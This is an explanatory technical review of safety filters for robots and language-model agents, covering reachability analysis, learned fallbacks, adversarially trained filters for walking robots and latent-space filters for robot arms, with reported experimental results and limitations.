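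Fisac and colleagues show one flight with the check and one without, which demonstrates the mechanism but gives no failure rate. The fan's effect also grew gradually towards the floor, so the quadrotor could detect it while it still had room to climb. A sudden gust at a height of 0.1 m might leave no time for this. The Gaussian process also takes only altitude and speed as inputs, so it can't describe a fan that someone switches on halfway through the flight. For conditions that change slowly, the researchers suggest adding time as an input so that older readings count for less.

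### Looking for a way back

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, avoid solving the game by assuming that the designer already has a simple backup controller and a small region that this controller never leaves. Before each action, their shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup controller then ran for N steps. A Gaussian process model predicts a sequence of ellipsoids that should contain the state with high probability. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid avoids the failure set and the last one lies inside the small region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

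The guarantee adds up the risks of the individual steps, so a run of 1,000 steps with a risk of at most 0.01% each stays safe with a probability of at least 90%. The proof requires that the Gaussian process be well calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty covers its errors, and that the predicted states be nearly normally distributed.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. They recorded some violations early in training, because the Gaussian process had too little data to be well calibrated, but none on any task at the end. The shield also reduced reward on some tasks. In one obstacle course, an unshielded agent with a constraint on its average cost earned 34.2 and broke the safety rule in every run, while the shielded agent earned 22.9 and never broke it.

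The hardest task was controlling a simulated hopping robot with 11 measured quantities and three motors. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller kept the robot upright and the learned policy never acted. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the region around it, and that finding large enough regions for such robots is still an open problem.

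### The cost of a grid

Fisac and colleagues could store V as a table because their model has only two variables. With 100 points per variable, such a table has 10,000 cells. A model of a quadrotor's full motion needs twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation:

| Number of state variables | Grid cells at 100 points each | Memory at 4 bytes per cell |
|---|---|---|
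| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

A coarser grid does not help much. A grid with only 10 points per variable still needs 10¹² cells for twelve variables, and its errors are far larger. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit of grid methods at about five variables.

Splitting a large problem into smaller ones can lose important interactions. Suppose one vehicle pursues two others and tries to cause a collision between any two of the three. An engineer could compute the unsafe states for each pair and combine the results, but no pairwise calculation would reveal that one vehicle may escape the pursuer by moving into the path of the other pursued vehicle.

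### A neural network in place of the grid

DeepReach replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. To train the network without being given correct values of V, the program picks random states and times, calculates the network's derivatives there, and inserts them into the variational inequality. The left-hand side should be zero, so training adjusts the network to reduce any remainder, called the residual. Training also penalises any difference between V and ℓ at time T, since a constant function can satisfy the inequality without describing the problem. It starts at time T and gradually extends to earlier times.

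Bansal and Tomlin build the network from sine functions because the residual and the fallback both depend on derivatives. Networks built from the more common piecewise linear functions represented the derivatives poorly and failed to find the right solution.

The first test of DeepReach was a game between two vehicles, one trying to collide with the other, for which an almost exact solution exists. With three variables for the vehicles' relative position and heading, training took 16 hours, and the learned unsafe region was wrong for 0.43% of the volume. Training on the same game described with six variables took 17 hours and gave similar accuracy. A game with one pursuer and two other vehicles, which has nine variables, took 20 hours, and DeepReach found additional unsafe states where the pursuer could force the other two to collide with each other. A reach-avoid problem with ten variables,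 in which two cars had to pass a stranded vehicle on a narrow road, took 25 hours.

Training time thus grew far more slowly than the size of a grid would, but Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to remove the growth in general. They suspect that these problems have a simpler underlying structure. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) still lists high-dimensional systems with complex dynamics and constraints as particularly difficult for DeepReach.

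The guarantee no longer holds with the network, because the network's residual is never exactly zero everywhere. The filter is too cautious where the estimate of V is too low, but it may treat an unsafe state as safe where the estimate is too high. In the wall example, an estimate that is 0.2 m too high delays braking until the vehicle is 2.8 m from the wall at 3 m/s. Under the worst disturbance, the vehicle then hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s despite full braking.

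### Restoring part of the guarantee

One remedy is to raise the threshold for V. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) look for the highest estimate of V at any state from which the learned fallback fails. If this is 0.2 m, the filter should accept only states with an estimate above 0.2 m. Lin and Bansal estimate this maximum from random samples because it is impossible to check every state. A single large error can then make the filter reject much of the true safe set.

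Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow some failures in return for a weaker guarantee. They draw N random starting states from the set to be certified, simulate the learned fallback from each, and count the k runs that fail. They then choose ε so that

Σ from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N runs. With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. If no run fails and β is 10⁻¹⁶, it takes about 368,000 runs to certify that 99.99% of the set is safe.

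In a three-vehicle problem, lowering the certified level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the certified volume by almost half. Lin and Bansal also studied a reach-avoid task in which a rocket had to land without entering no-go zones. At first they could not certify any region at 99.99%, but they could certify a sizeable region after retraining the network on the outcomes of simulated landings.

These percentages are for randomly drawn starting states, but an agent may not visit states at random. If it spends most of its time near the edge of the safe set, where a small error in V can matter most, it may fail more often than these percentages indicate. The simulations also contained no disturbance, and Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work, so a certificate of this kind would not yet cover a quadrotor in wind. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) aims for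 a formal bound on the network's error, which is stronger than a statistical estimate. Such a bound gives one region that certainly lies inside the true reachable set and another that certainly contains it.

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changes the training so that errors tend to fall on the safe side. DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally. ConDR builds the network so that V can never exceed ℓ, and trains it so that V rises at a rate of at least ε when the controller acts optimally. If V never exceeds ℓ and never falls under optimal control, the closest approach cannot be lower than V's starting value, so V is a safe underestimate. A network could meet both conditions by classifying every state as unsafe, so ConDR adds a training term to discourage this. Without that term and the others that limit caution, the network did classify every state as unsafe.

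They used the learned functions as filters in simulation, with 400 starting states for each of three to five trained networks. The researchers had not verified that these starts were safe, so even a perfect filter might not have prevented every collision:

| Task | State variables | Collisions without filter | With DeepReach | With ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative positions | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
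| Two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three cooperating vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor near a cylinder | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

ConDR intervened about as often as DeepReach, except on the quadrotor, where it acted on 1.4% of steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach. The proof that V is a safe underestimate applies to the exact solution of the modified equation, but the trained networks broke its conditions on 1% to 3% of sampled states. In the six-variable aircraft game, 7.8% of runs that started from states known to be safe ended in a collision when the pursuer used a learned worst-case strategy.

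The margin ε also protects against errors in the model. In the two aircraft games, Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than in the filter's model. Collision rates stayed level until the relative error in the speeds reached roughly ε, then rose. A larger ε allowed for larger errors but made the learned unsafe region less accurate, so the designer has to trade one against the other, as with the limit on the wind. The 13-variable quadrotor flew without any disturbance, so its results do not show how well the filter would work with a fan blowing.

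## A walking robot that is pulled while it walks

In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built a safety filter for four-legged robots, whose motion takes 36 variables to describe. Six give the position and orientation of the torso, and twelve give the angles of the joints, three in each leg. The other 18 are the rates at which the first 18 change. A table with 100 points per variable would need 10⁷² cells.

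The controllable input is a set of twelve adjustments, one for each joint. The uncontrollable input is a force of up to 50 N, roughly the weight of 5 kg, which can act on any point of the torso in any direction. The robot fails if any part other than a foot touches the ground.

No computer can solve this game on a grid, so the researchers had two neural networks play it many times in a physics simulator. One network became the fallback policy. The other, the adversary, learned to choose forces that make the robot fall. The method needs only the simulator's output, so nobody has to write equations for how the feet strike and leave the ground.

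### Training both sides

The training method comes from Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, short for Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety. At each step of a simulated game, the fallback chooses u and the adversary chooses w. The simulator returns the next state x′ and its distance from failure, ℓ(x′). A third network, the critic, estimates Q(x, u, w), the closest approach to failure that will follow. Training moves this estimate towards

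(1 − γ) ℓ(x′) + γ min{ ℓ(x′), Q(x′, u′, w′) }

where u′ and w′ are the two sides' choices in the next state and γ is again a discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99, ℓ(x′) is 0.3, and the critic predicts that the robot will later come within 0.1 of failure. The new target is 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.102. As γ approaches 1, the calculation approaches the Hamilton-Jacobi game that the quadrotor's filter solved on a grid. The program then adjusts the fallback to raise Q and the adversary to lower it.

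The program updates the adversary more often than the fallback, because a safe fallback has to withstand the adversary's best response to it. It also keeps a leaderboard of earlier versions of both, ranked by how often they win, and picks the fallback's opponents from it. Otherwise, the fallback might learn to beat only the latest adversary.

### A car small enough to check

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with five state variables, few enough to compute a nearly exact solution on a grid and compare the networks with it. The grid held about 91 million values, while the learned policy had about 70,000 parameters.

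The learned fallback failed from 10.4% of the states from which the best controller would have stayed safe. These failures make a filter too cautious, but errors by the learned adversary are more dangerous because they can make an unsafe state look safe. Simulation with the learned adversary wrongly predicted safety for 12% of the states from which the fallback would fail against the worst disturbance.

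The researchers then compared three filters, each running the car from 395 starting states under attack by the grid's optimal adversary:

| How the filter checks an action | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Asks the critic whether the action is safe | 94% |
| Simulates one game against an adversary | 99% |
| Allows for every disturbance within the limit | 100% |

For the last check, the program simulates the fallback without any disturbance, then computes the region around that path that disturbances could push the car into at each step. It accepts the action if none of these regions touches the failure set. Hsu and colleagues prove that the car then stays safe for the length of the simulation under any disturbance within the assumed limit. If the last region also lies inside a set that the car can stay in forever, the guarantee holds indefinitely.

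This guarantee doesn't depend on how well either network learned, but it makes the filter more cautious. Nguyen and colleagues report that the filter overrode the agent about five times as often as one based on the grid. For the walking robot, they therefore simulated a single game and gave up the proof.

### One decision of the filter

The gameplay filter needs a target set that the robot can reach quickly and stay in. Nguyen and colleagues chose a crouched stance with all four feet on the ground, in which a simple leg controller can keep the robot standing. They chose the limits of this set by experiment, so the method assumes that the set is safe.

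Suppose the robot is about to lift a front leg while someone pulls on a rope tied to its torso. The filter decides as follows:

1. The robot estimates its state from its joint and motion sensors and sends the estimate to a nearby computer, together with the walking policy it proposes to follow.
2. The computer places a simulated robot in the same state. The walking policy takes the first step while the adversary chooses a force.
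3. The fallback takes control of the simulated robot, and the adversary continues to push and pull for up to 300 steps, or 3 seconds.
4. The simulated robot wins if it reaches the crouched stance without falling. It loses if it falls or runs out of time.
5. After a win, the real robot keeps walking. After a loss, it switches to the fallback.

With m(x) again zero or more only in the target set, the score of the game is

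max over τ of min{ m(x_τ), min over s ≤ τ of ℓ(x_s) }

For each time τ, the inner part takes the worse of two numbers: how well the robot meets the target stance at that time, and how close it has come to falling by then. The robot wins if this score is at least zero for some τ, so a fall after it reaches the stance doesn't count. The leg controller is supposed to prevent such a fall.

The robot requests a decision about 3.5 times a second. The answer takes time to arrive, so it applies to the next block of steps, and the simulation runs the walking policy for a whole block before the fallback takes over. Most of the delay comes from the wireless connection. The simulation runs on one core of a laptop processor.

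*The Safety Filter* (2024), a review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac, divides a safety filter into a monitor that predicts whether an action is safe, a fallback policy, and a rule for intervening. For the walking robot, the monitor is the simulated game, and the rule is to switch completely from one policy to the other. The rule in the car's quadratic program was to change the agent's command as little as possible.

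Counting a timeout as a loss protects the robot when the filter simulates only a few steps ahead. In a simulated test, the filter prevented every fall even when it simulated only ten steps ahead, although it intervened more often. A version that checked only for falls within those ten steps led to more falls than the walking policy alone, because it missed falls that came just afterwards.

### Tests with a rope and foam mounds

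Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on two commercial robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2. The walking policy was a hand-written program rather than a learned agent. A person pulled each robot with a rope attached to a force meter. The S40 also crossed a 2-by-4-metre area with a 15-degree slope and two foam mounds, 5 and 15 cm high. The researchers had trained the filter only on flat ground, and it had no camera.

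| S40 controller | Pulled: runs without a fall | Pulls withstood | Steps overridden | Rough ground: runs without a fall | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | – | 5 of 10 | – |
| With a filter that asks the critic | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 10% | 5 of 10 | 22% |
| With the gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 17% | 10 of 10 | 19% |

In the three runs where the robot fell despite the gameplay filter, the peak force was at least 52.7 N, just above the limit used in training. The filter also slowed the robot, which took 41.2 seconds on average to reach the goal on rough ground, compared with 16.4 seconds in the runs that the walking policy completed alone.

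The Go2 fell in all ten runs with the hand-written policy, once when the force peaked at only 15.3 N. With the filter added, it stayed up in eight of ten runs, including one with a peak of 215 N, and fell only at forces above 104 N. With the manufacturer's walking controller and no filter, it stayed up in seven of ten runs. These results show that the filter can make a poor walking controller about as stable as a good one, but they don't show whether it would improve a good one.

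The researchers warn that comparisons between these runs are rough, because a person cannot pull exactly the same way twice. In a separate test on the S40, they measured the largest force that each fallback withstood. The fallback trained with random forces withstood only 43 N in one direction, less than the 50 N limit. The gameplay filter's fallback withstood at least 59 N from every direction tested. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the more ways a force can vary, the less likely a random choice is to be the worst one.

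### An adversary trained to beat the filter

Real forces can exceed 50 N, and a simulator can model a motor or a slippery floor inaccurately. The robots handled some conditions outside the model, but the method does not guarantee that they will. The filter can also fail within the model, because it simulates only one adversary, which may not have found the worst forces.

To look for such failures, Nguyen and colleagues trained new adversaries in simulation, each against a particular controller. They ran 1,000 games for each pairing of controller and adversary, always from the same starting states. With the gameplay filter, the robot avoided falling in 84% to 89% of games with random forces and in 35% to 45% of games against adversaries trained on other controllers. Against the adversary trained on the filter itself, it avoided falling in 3% of games.

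Some of the starting states may have been impossible to survive from, but this cannot explain the whole result, because the learned fallback survived 17% of games against the same adversary when it acted alone from the start. The filter probably did worse because it leaves the walking policy in control until the adversary it simulates would win. By then, a better adversary may already have put the robot in a position from which it cannot recover.

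Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write that the method should not be in sole charge of a system where a failure would be unacceptable, because they cannot prove that training finds the worst adversary. They nevertheless defend the design on two grounds:

- If the simulated robot falls, the filter has found a specific sequence of forces, within the limits, that would make the robot fall unless the filter intervened. A critic's low score gives no such evidence. The argument assumes that the simulator is accurate, and it does not cover games that the robot loses by running out of time.
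- A worst-case requirement makes clear what the designer promises. Engineers certify a lift for every load up to its limit, not for 95% of them. If the filter guards against something irrelevant, the designer can remove it from the list of conditions.

The second argument supports a 50 N requirement, but the test with the new adversaries indicates that the filter does not yet meet it.

Later work improved the training. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a modified version of ISAACS converges to a local solution of the game, where the adversary cannot get stronger through small changes, although a very different attack might still be stronger. MAGICS also made a Go2 more robust to a person's tugs than ISAACS did. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses MAGICS to train filters for robots that compete in a touchdown game, with 62 observed quantities and 12 control inputs. Each robot's filter trains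 against an opponent that tries to make it fail, so the uncontrollable input is now another robot's behaviour.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) deals with targets where the robot is not yet safe on arrival. The crouched stance avoids this difficulty because the leg controller can hold it, but a robot cannot crouch mid-jump. In the paper, a Go2 has to jump across a 25 cm gap, and in simulation an adversary applies forces of up to 30 N. With an ordinary reach-avoid filter, the robot often reached the far side but could then fall while landing or regaining its balance. The new filter requires the robot to cross, land and remain safe afterwards, and it succeeded significantly more often than the two filters it was compared with.

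### Older systems with a fallback

Engineers used fallbacks to protect systems from unreliable controllers well before they trained adversaries. In 2001, Lui Sha described Simplex, an architecture that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to gain the abilities of the first while keeping the safety of the second (Crenshaw, 2008). Ordinary software can use the same idea. For example, a program can try a fast but unproven sorting routine, check whether the output is in order, and use a simple, proven routine if it is not. Only the check and the simple routine need to be correct. In the gameplay filter, by contrast, the fallback and the adversary that the check relies on are both neural networks.

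Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, plan a new fallback at every step instead of training one in advance. Their predictive safety filter looks for a sequence of N actions that keeps the system within its limits and ends in a known safe set. Among all such plans, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal:

minimise |u_agent − u₀|

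subject to every predicted state and action staying within its limits, and the last state lying in the safe set

If the agent's action can begin a safe plan, the filter passes it unchanged. If the filter finds no full-length plan, it uses the remaining steps of the last successful one, which still lead to the safe set. For example, if the filter finds a ten-step plan now but no new plan at the next step, nine steps of the old plan remain. Once the system reaches the safe set, a separate controller can keep it there.

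When the model is uncertain, the filter surrounds the planned path with a region that should contain the true path with a chosen probability, and tightens the limits to leave room for that region. However, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even small deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that allows violations of the limits at a penalty, so it always has a solution. Solving it brings the system back to states where the original filter works.

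*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares the states in which three other fallback-based methods leave the agent's action unchanged. A filter with a better fallback can generally intervene later.

The F-16 fighter uses a fallback of this kind in regular service. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map, and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command states that the system should act only when necessary to prevent a collision.

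According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated. The laboratory also states that controlled flight into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these, though that figure describes the system's capability rather than recorded saves.

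This system overrides a human pilot rather than a learned policy. Popular Science describes two of the saves, in which pilots had lost consciousness over Nevada in 2020. An unconscious pilot does not resist the recovery, but a learned agent might steer back towards the ground as soon as the filter returned control.

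## A camera-guided robot arm and a car driven by a language model

The filter for the walking robot used 36 known quantities, and a simulator could predict how each would change. For many everyday tasks, nobody can write down such a list. A robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but the sweets are hidden from its cameras, and there are no practical equations for how a soft bag folds. An agent built on a language model has a similar problem because it receives information about its surroundings only as text. In both cases, researchers have replaced the list with a latent state, which is a representation that a neural network learns from data, and have computed the safe set in the space of these latent states.

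### Learning the state from pictures

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for an arm that handles an open bag of Skittles. It has four learned parts:

- The world model turns camera pictures into a latent state z and predicts the next latent state z′ after an action u.
- The failure classifier ℓ(z) is positive if the pictures look safe and negative if they show a failure, such as sweets on the table.
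- The safety value function V(z) has the same meaning as for the quadrotor.
- The fallback policy again keeps V as high as possible.

Two cameras recorded 15 pictures a second. DINOv2, an existing vision network, represents each picture as 256 patches of 384 numbers, or 98,304 numbers in all. The researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of the arm picking up the bag without a spill, and 150 of it spilling sweets. They marked the pictures of spills by hand and trained the classifier to score safe pictures at least δ and failures at most −δ.

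The classifier recognises a spill only when it is visible. By then the arm may have made its mistake long before, for example by jerking up the closed end of the bag. The value function looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over u of E[ V(z′) ] }

Here E is the average over the possible next states that the world model predicts. Reinforcement learning finds V and the fallback, using the same kind of discounting as for the walking robot. This training uses only the world model's predictions, so it requires no more real spills of sweets.

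While the arm is running, the filter predicts the latent state z′ that the proposed action would lead to. It passes the action if V(z′) is above 0.3 and switches to the fallback otherwise.

The uncontrollable input is how the sweets slide inside the bag. The world model for the real arm predicts a single next state for each action, so the filter does not allow for variation in this sliding. Its only protection against surprises is the margin of 0.3.

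### Cars, blocks and Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which they could compute the safe set on a grid. They compared a filter that received pictures and the car's heading with one that received the exact state. The picture-based filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe, and the exact-state filter 1.1%. From 250 starting states where safety was possible, the picture-based fallback kept the car safe in 240 cases and the exact-state fallback in 246.

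In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. In one recorded run, a red block was on its side at step 28, but V had turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The researchers also tried a filter that estimates the probability of failure and blocks actions above a chosen risk limit. Each version ran from 50 starting positions:

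| Filter | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Not lifted, no fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

For the real arm, the researchers deliberately trained a poor policy to imitate people who lifted the bag by its closed end. This was harmless during the demonstrations because the researchers had sealed the opening from the inside. With an open bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it.

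The filter's training data included only red Skittles bags on a wooden table. It also prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the vision network recognised the new bags as similar, while the world model kept predicting the motion of a Skittles bag.

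### Predicted escapes that cannot happen

The M&M's test shows how a latent filter can fail without any sign of trouble. A world model makes predictions even for situations unlike its training data, and it may predict a safe outcome. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training data contained no pictures of the car inside a purple forbidden area. When the world model predicted a drive into that area, it showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions learns that driving into the area is harmless.

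Seo and colleagues treat unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state as a probability distribution, and measure how much the networks disagree:

d = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H measures how spread out a distribution is. Suppose two weather forecasters both give a 50% chance of rain. Their average is uncertain, but so is each forecast, and d is zero. If one is sure of rain and the other is sure of sunshine, the average is just as uncertain but neither forecast is, so d is large. A high d therefore points to missing data rather than to chance. The new measure of safety is

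min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − d) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. It is negative if the pictures show a failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold ε. The value function then leads the arm away from both.

To set ε, the researchers use recordings kept out of training. For each one, they find the level that d stays below for most of the recording. With 99 recordings and an allowed error of 5%, ε is the 95th smallest of these levels. A new recording of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of a level above ε.

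This guarantee limits false alarms, but it does not limit how many dangers the filter misses, because all the networks may agree on the same wrong prediction. The number missed also depends heavily on the threshold ε. In a test with the simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calculated threshold, but only 43% when the researchers raised it by 0.3.

In another simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without bringing down the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the earlier latent filter and 20% with the new one. But the new filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the earlier filter, and left 8% of runs unfinished instead of 1%. A version that did not separate missing data from chance failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs, but left 28% unfinished. On a real arm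 playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences that had toppled the tower, and fewer failed with the new filter than with the earlier one.

Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances occur while the filter runs, and their value function still averages over the next states. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that filters of this kind may overestimate safety. Its method adds a disturbance to the latent state and searches a calibrated set of plausible predictions for the worst one. This search plays the same role as the opponent that the walking robot's filter trained against.

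Even a perfect prediction cannot restore information the encoder has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps, and that a certificate for the latent state does not automatically apply to the real system. For instance, a bag sealed from the inside may look just like an open one. If both have the same latent state, the filter must either block a harmless lift of the sealed bag or allow a spill from the open one.

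### Smaller corrections

The filter for the Skittles bag switches completely from the agent to the fallback, so it can prevent a spill by never letting the arm lift the bag. A barrier function, like the one in the car that follows another driver, would allow smaller corrections. But *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the existing value functions do not work as barriers.

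The first is the classifier, whose score is nearly constant among safe states and drops suddenly at the edge of failure. V therefore has the same shape, and the filter gives almost every action the same high value until it is too late for a small correction. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, limiting how steeply ℓ changes also limits how steeply V changes. They therefore penalise steep changes between safe and failed examples, which requires no extra labels.

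The second reason is that V learns mostly from the fallback's cautious actions, but a barrier has to evaluate the agent's actions, which may be quite different. The researchers now take half of the training data from a policy that performs the task.

With Q(z, u) as the value after action u, the filter picks the action closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies

Q(z, u) − ε ≥ α ( V(z) − ε )

where ε is a small margin for errors and α is between 0 and 1. If V(z) is 0.45, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85, the chosen action must have a value of at least 0.39. The filter draws thousands of candidate actions and can check 7,600 of them in about 10 milliseconds.

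The researchers then ran each filter 60 times on the real arm, 20 times from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Bag not lifted | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the fallback | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier with both changes | 0% | 20% | 80% |

In every run that would have ended in a spill, the switching filter made the arm leave the bag on the table. The barrier instead guided the arm to a safer grasp in many of these runs. With the barrier, the arm still failed to lift the bag in 20% of runs, all from one starting position, because the barrier's corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations that the agent had not learned to handle.

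### Constraints written in words

Each of these filters enforces one rule and must be retrained to enforce a new one. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a single filter that receives the rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". A large network from π0.5, an existing robot policy, combines the sentence, the camera images and the arm's position into one latent state. The same scene can therefore have a different safety value for each rule.

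The researchers compared this filter with separate filters for the individual rules, in 50 simulated scenes per task:

| Task and measure | No filter | Separate filters | One filter for all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Moving a block: task completed | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
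| Stacking three blocks: took them in the right order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 34% | 52% |

The single filter therefore performs about as well as separate filters, but neither approach is reliable. Interpreting the images is only part of the difficulty, since the collision rate in the block-moving task was still 46% when the single filter received the exact position of every object.

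Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether the filter kept the arm away from only the objects named in the rule or from all objects. In the block-moving task, they steered the arm towards one forbidden object and one permitted object. The arm touched the permitted object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 60% and 52%, so the rule had little effect.

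During training, the simulator's exact distances determined what counted as a failure. Such distances would not work for a rule about spilling, so the researchers tested whether models that read pictures and text could recognise failures. The best of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56% of failures, and several detected almost none. Adding a new kind of rule therefore still requires a measurement or labelled examples.

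### A history of text as the state

For an agent built on a language model, text is also the observation and the action. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to such agents. Its filter is ReGuard, short for "recovery guardrail". "Guardrail" is the usual name for a program that checks what a language model reads or writes.

The true state s of the world might be the position of a car or the balance of a bank account. The agent sees only text o about it, such as a description of the road or the contents of a web page. The latent state z encodes the recent history of observations and actions, up to the limit of the model's context window. The agent writes an action u, such as "steer left", and the outside world turns it into a physical change, such as a movement of the wheels.

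Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens in the world, whereas most guardrails look for dangerous wording. They measure the distance from failure with a function ℓ(s). For a shopping agent, ℓ can be the budget minus the total in the cart. A sentence such as "add to cart" is harmless in itself, but a series of them can use up the budget.

The value function has nearly the same form as for the robot arm:

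V(z) = max over u of min{ ℓ(s′), E[ V(z′) ] }

where s′ is the next true state and z′ is the history with the latest action and observation added. The filter passes the agent's proposed action if its estimated value is positive and writes an action of its own otherwise.

### What averaging does to the guarantee

The safe set for the corridor required an action that works for every uncontrollable input. In the equation above, E is instead an average over the next observations. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with V = 2 metres or to one with V = −1 metre, where failure is unavoidable. The average is 0.5 metres, so the filter allows the action if the car is safe at the next step, despite the 50% chance of unavoidable failure. A worst-case filter would use −1 metre and block the action.

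The average doesn't limit the probability of failure either, because a large distance in the good outcome can offset a likely bad one. If the good outcome had a value of 20 metres instead of 2, the filter would pass the action even with a 95% chance of the bad outcome. A positive V therefore corresponds to membership of the safe set only if each action has a single possible result.

Pandya and colleagues note that several true states may be consistent with the same history, and that a robust filter would have to prevent failure in all of them. They refer to the worst-case theory for this, but use a single state estimate to keep the presentation simple. For the robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues suggest using the worst of several sampled predictions, or a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Either would make the filter more cautious, though the worst of a few samples may still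 miss a rare disturbance.

In ReGuard's driving test, the car's present position and steering command fully determine its next position, so the average and worst cases are the same. The test also has no wind or other traffic, so its results show how well the filter can plan from text but don't measure its ability to withstand uncontrolled inputs.

### Teaching a small model to drive

The car moves at a constant 10 m/s along a track with two obstacles. Every half second the model reads a description of the car's position and heading, the distances to the obstacles and the edges of the track, and the distance to the goal. It then answers A, B or C to steer right, go straight or steer left. Pandya and colleagues chose this task because they could closely approximate the ideal filter and compare ReGuard with it.

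ReGuard is a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with about one billion parameters. A language model scores each token, or piece of text, that might come next, and the researchers retrained this one so that its scores estimate safety values. They allowed only the tokens that together made up 90% of the original model's probability, because a model that can choose any of 128,256 tokens tends to drift into gibberish.

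The training moves the score of an action towards

(1 − γ) min{ m, ℓ } + γ min{ ℓ, max{ m, highest score of any action in the next state } }

where m is again positive in the target set, here the end of the track, and both m and ℓ refer to the next position. With γ = 0.99, training took 66 hours on one graphics card.

In the first test, each model drove the car by itself:

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
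|---|---|---|
| Small network that knows the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to copy that network's answers | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
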